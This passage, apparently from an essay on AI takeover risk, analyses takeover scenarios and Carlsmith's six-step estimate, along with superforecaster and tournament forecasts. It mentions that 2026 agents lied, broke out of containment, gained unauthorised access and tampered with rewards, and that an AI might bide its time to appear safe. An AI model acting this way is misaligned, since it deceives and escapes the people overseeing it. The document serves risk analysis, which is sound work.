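The table compares the scenarios by what the AI starts with, what it would find hardest to obtain and how much it needs people to cooperate.

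| Scenario | Starting resources | Hardest conversion | Reliance on human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level copies | Many copies, on a company's hardware | Getting property that is safe from shutdown | High until the AIs have a headquarters and robots |
| Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's book | A stolen copy of itself | Turning laboratory access into factories that copy themselves | Some at first, none later |
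| Extinction by weapon, as RAND studied it | Not specified | Keeping itself running without people | High before the attack, none afterwards |
| *AI 2027* | The trust of a company, then of governments | Staying trusted while people build the robots | Very high until the robots can run the economy |
| Gradual disempowerment | Whatever people delegate, a little at a time | Turning delegated work into control that people can't take back | Constant, though nobody has to want the result |
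| AI-enabled coup | A leader's automated forces | Turning the leader's power into its own | High, but only from a few people |

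## How far estimates of takeover risk depend on resources

Scenarios describe how a takeover could happen, but not how likely one is. People who have studied the question put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century anywhere from far below 1% to more than 50%. Nobody can check these numbers against past takeovers, so they are weak evidence about the actual risk. They are more useful for showing how much a person's estimate depends on their beliefs about resources.

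### Six steps to a catastrophe

The estimate that Carlsmith (2021) makes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is especially useful for this because he splits it into six steps. Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He estimated the chance that by 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that ruins most of humanity's potential. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

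1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power could do for them and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
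4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. A takeover as defined here needs only the first five steps, which multiply to 5.4%.

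The resource argument is mainly about the fifth step. Carlsmith says that gaining power is far from trivial for an AI that seeks it, and that it depends on how easily the AI could hide, break into computers, obtain chips and money, control automated factories and weapons, and get people to work for it. He gave this step a 40% probability because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is far short of defeating humanity. But he also thought that a world where AI systems had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

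If the probabilities of the other steps stay the same, lowering the fifth from 40% to 10% cuts the total to 1.3%, and raising it to 80% doubles the total to about 10%. Even if success at the fifth step were certain, the total would be just under 13%, about two and a half times Carlsmith's 2021 estimate. So on his other figures, someone who completely rejects the resource argument should put the risk of takeover at about 13%, and someone who thinks the argument makes takeover impossible should put it at zero.

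The earlier steps also affect the total. The hacking results of 2026 make it easier to believe that the first two are practically certain, and someone who now believes this but leaves the other estimates unchanged gets a total of about 10%.

### Why the other steps would change too

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even if the steps affect one another. Changing one probability while keeping the others fixed is less reliable, because a different belief about resources would probably change several of them.

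The fourth step already requires resources, because an AI on a few rented servers can't easily cause $1 trillion of damage. By the fifth step, then, the AI has resources as well as intelligence. Someone who finds the resource argument convincing should probably lower the probabilities of both steps. With 25% for the fourth and 10% for the fifth, the overall probability is 0.5%.

An AI's chance of success also affects whether it would try. Carlsmith notes that systems that understand strategy well are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. If an AI waited for a better chance, the fourth step would become less likely, but the AI would look safer than it is.

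Believing that an AI lacks the resources to take over can make a takeover more likely. A company that is sure its AI could never take over has less reason to be careful about where it uses it, and may give it control of warehouses, accounts or drones. The AI would then have some of the resources it was thought to lack.

A failed attempt may also serve as a warning. In 2021, Carlsmith listed behaviour that should worry people if it appeared in early systems: lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and tampering with rewards. AI agents did versions of all of these in 2026. He expected such warnings to help, but not necessarily enough. For example, training that punishes an AI for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect, and some developers may carry on even when they know the problem is unsolved. If material obstacles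 make early attempts fail, people will have more time to respond, but this will help only if they use it.

A simple example shows how much these connections can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that resources are easy for an AI to acquire. If they are easy, the fourth step has a probability of 90% and the fifth 70%. If they are hard, the figures are 40% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, exactly Carlsmith's numbers, and they multiply to 26%. But the true chance of both steps happening is

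$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 \times 0.1) = 0.335$$

An AI that has already caused $1 trillion of damage has probably found resources easy to get, so the right figure for the fifth step is 52%, which makes Carlsmith's total 6.6%. He warns that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and the mistake in this example is a failure to do so.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the overall structure of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas the reviewer would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, so a long list of required steps tends to make the outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety. Carlsmith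 tried a version with three steps and versions that asked about avoiding catastrophe, and each time he put the risk at about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was already used to his six steps.

### Eightfold disagreement about one step

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over periods of months or a few years. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked some of them to review Carlsmith's report, and he published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares his figures with their medians from May 2023:

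| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build capable AI and have trouble making it safe, but much more optimistic about what would happen next. They disagreed most about the fifth step, where his figure is eight times theirs. Adopting their 5% for that step alone would have reduced his total to about 0.6%.

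A forecaster could choose a low figure for the fifth step, such as 5%, for reasons other than the resource argument. They might expect governments to react strongly after $1 trillion of damage, or other AI systems to help stop the dangerous ones. When 21 of the superforecasters first answered separately in 2022, their figures for this step ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 13.5%. The median fell to 5% after they discussed the questions and others joined them.

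Carlsmith became somewhat less sure of his own view but did not move far towards theirs, because he found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive. He also thinks the sixth step is largely an ethical question, where a good forecasting record is less relevant.

### People in the Sahara

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group about AI and other dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive.

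Physical obstacles were among the main reasons forecasters gave for low estimates. Several teams argued that finding and killing almost everyone would take enormous effort. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. A third expected the world's armed forces to attack an AI that tried to take over mines, chip supplies and robot factories. Some forecasters also doubted that people would give AI control of critical systems. Others replied that people would do so because it was more efficient. They added that an AI could use engineered diseases or invent new weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once.

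Like RAND's study, the argument about the Sahara concerns extinction, not takeover. The argument about armed forces is more relevant because it concerns whether an AI could build an industrial base while people tried to stop it.

One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said that people in their group barely argued and that most superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in depth. If so, the low estimates might have come from people who hadn't thought about the subject for long. The institute's next study tested that explanation.

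### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

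Both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some concerned participants lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, rather than because of anything the sceptics said.

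Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society will respond, and whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The last is a form of the resource argument. Comparing questions that require different numbers of deaths gives a rough idea of how much it mattered:

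| Outcome by 2100 | Less worried group | More worried group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Tournament: AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Collaboration: AI kills over 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Collaboration: AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

In the collaboration, the groups' estimates were much closer in relative terms when the AI didn't have to kill the remaining survivors. But the concerned group's estimate was still 32 times the sceptics', so the difficulty of reaching remote places can't explain most of the disagreement. Physical obstacles in general may explain more of it, since killing 60% of humanity would also take considerable resources.

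Two other answers bear more directly on the distinction between intelligence and power. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The typical sceptic therefore expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century but to become the more powerful side only about 350 years later. Some sceptics explained that an AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still require humans.

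The groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement is therefore about speed. Someone who expects conversion to take centuries can take the danger seriously and still give it a tiny probability of happening by 2100.

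New evidence might bring the groups together, but only slowly. One of the best questions the researchers found for this was whether METR or a similar organisation would show before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The sceptics said that new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully would influence them most. Both are largely matters of resources and conversion. The concerned group cared more about progress in giving AI systems the right goals.

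### Small samples and borrowed track records

The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so their medians don't show how common each view is. Carlsmith warns that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it. He tried low and high values for his six steps and got overall estimates from about 1% to 40%. His own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

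Definitions make these estimates as hard to interpret as small samples do. In the collaboration, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that took control and kept billions of people working would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe partly because they had come to think takeover was more likely than catastrophe in this sense, so their estimate fell even though they were more worried about takeover.

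Wording affects larger surveys too. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording alone probably made a large difference.

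Superforecasters' past success is also limited evidence that they are right about AI catastrophe, because the average question in one large forecasting competition stayed open for 214 days, whereas the questions about AI catastrophe run to 2070 or 2100. In the tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a later check which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that happened. Both groups therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to raise the estimate for Carlsmith's first step. It is a much weaker reason to raise the estimate for the fifth, because someone who was wrong about how soon an AI could solve olympiad problems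 may still be right about how long it would take to build an army of robots.
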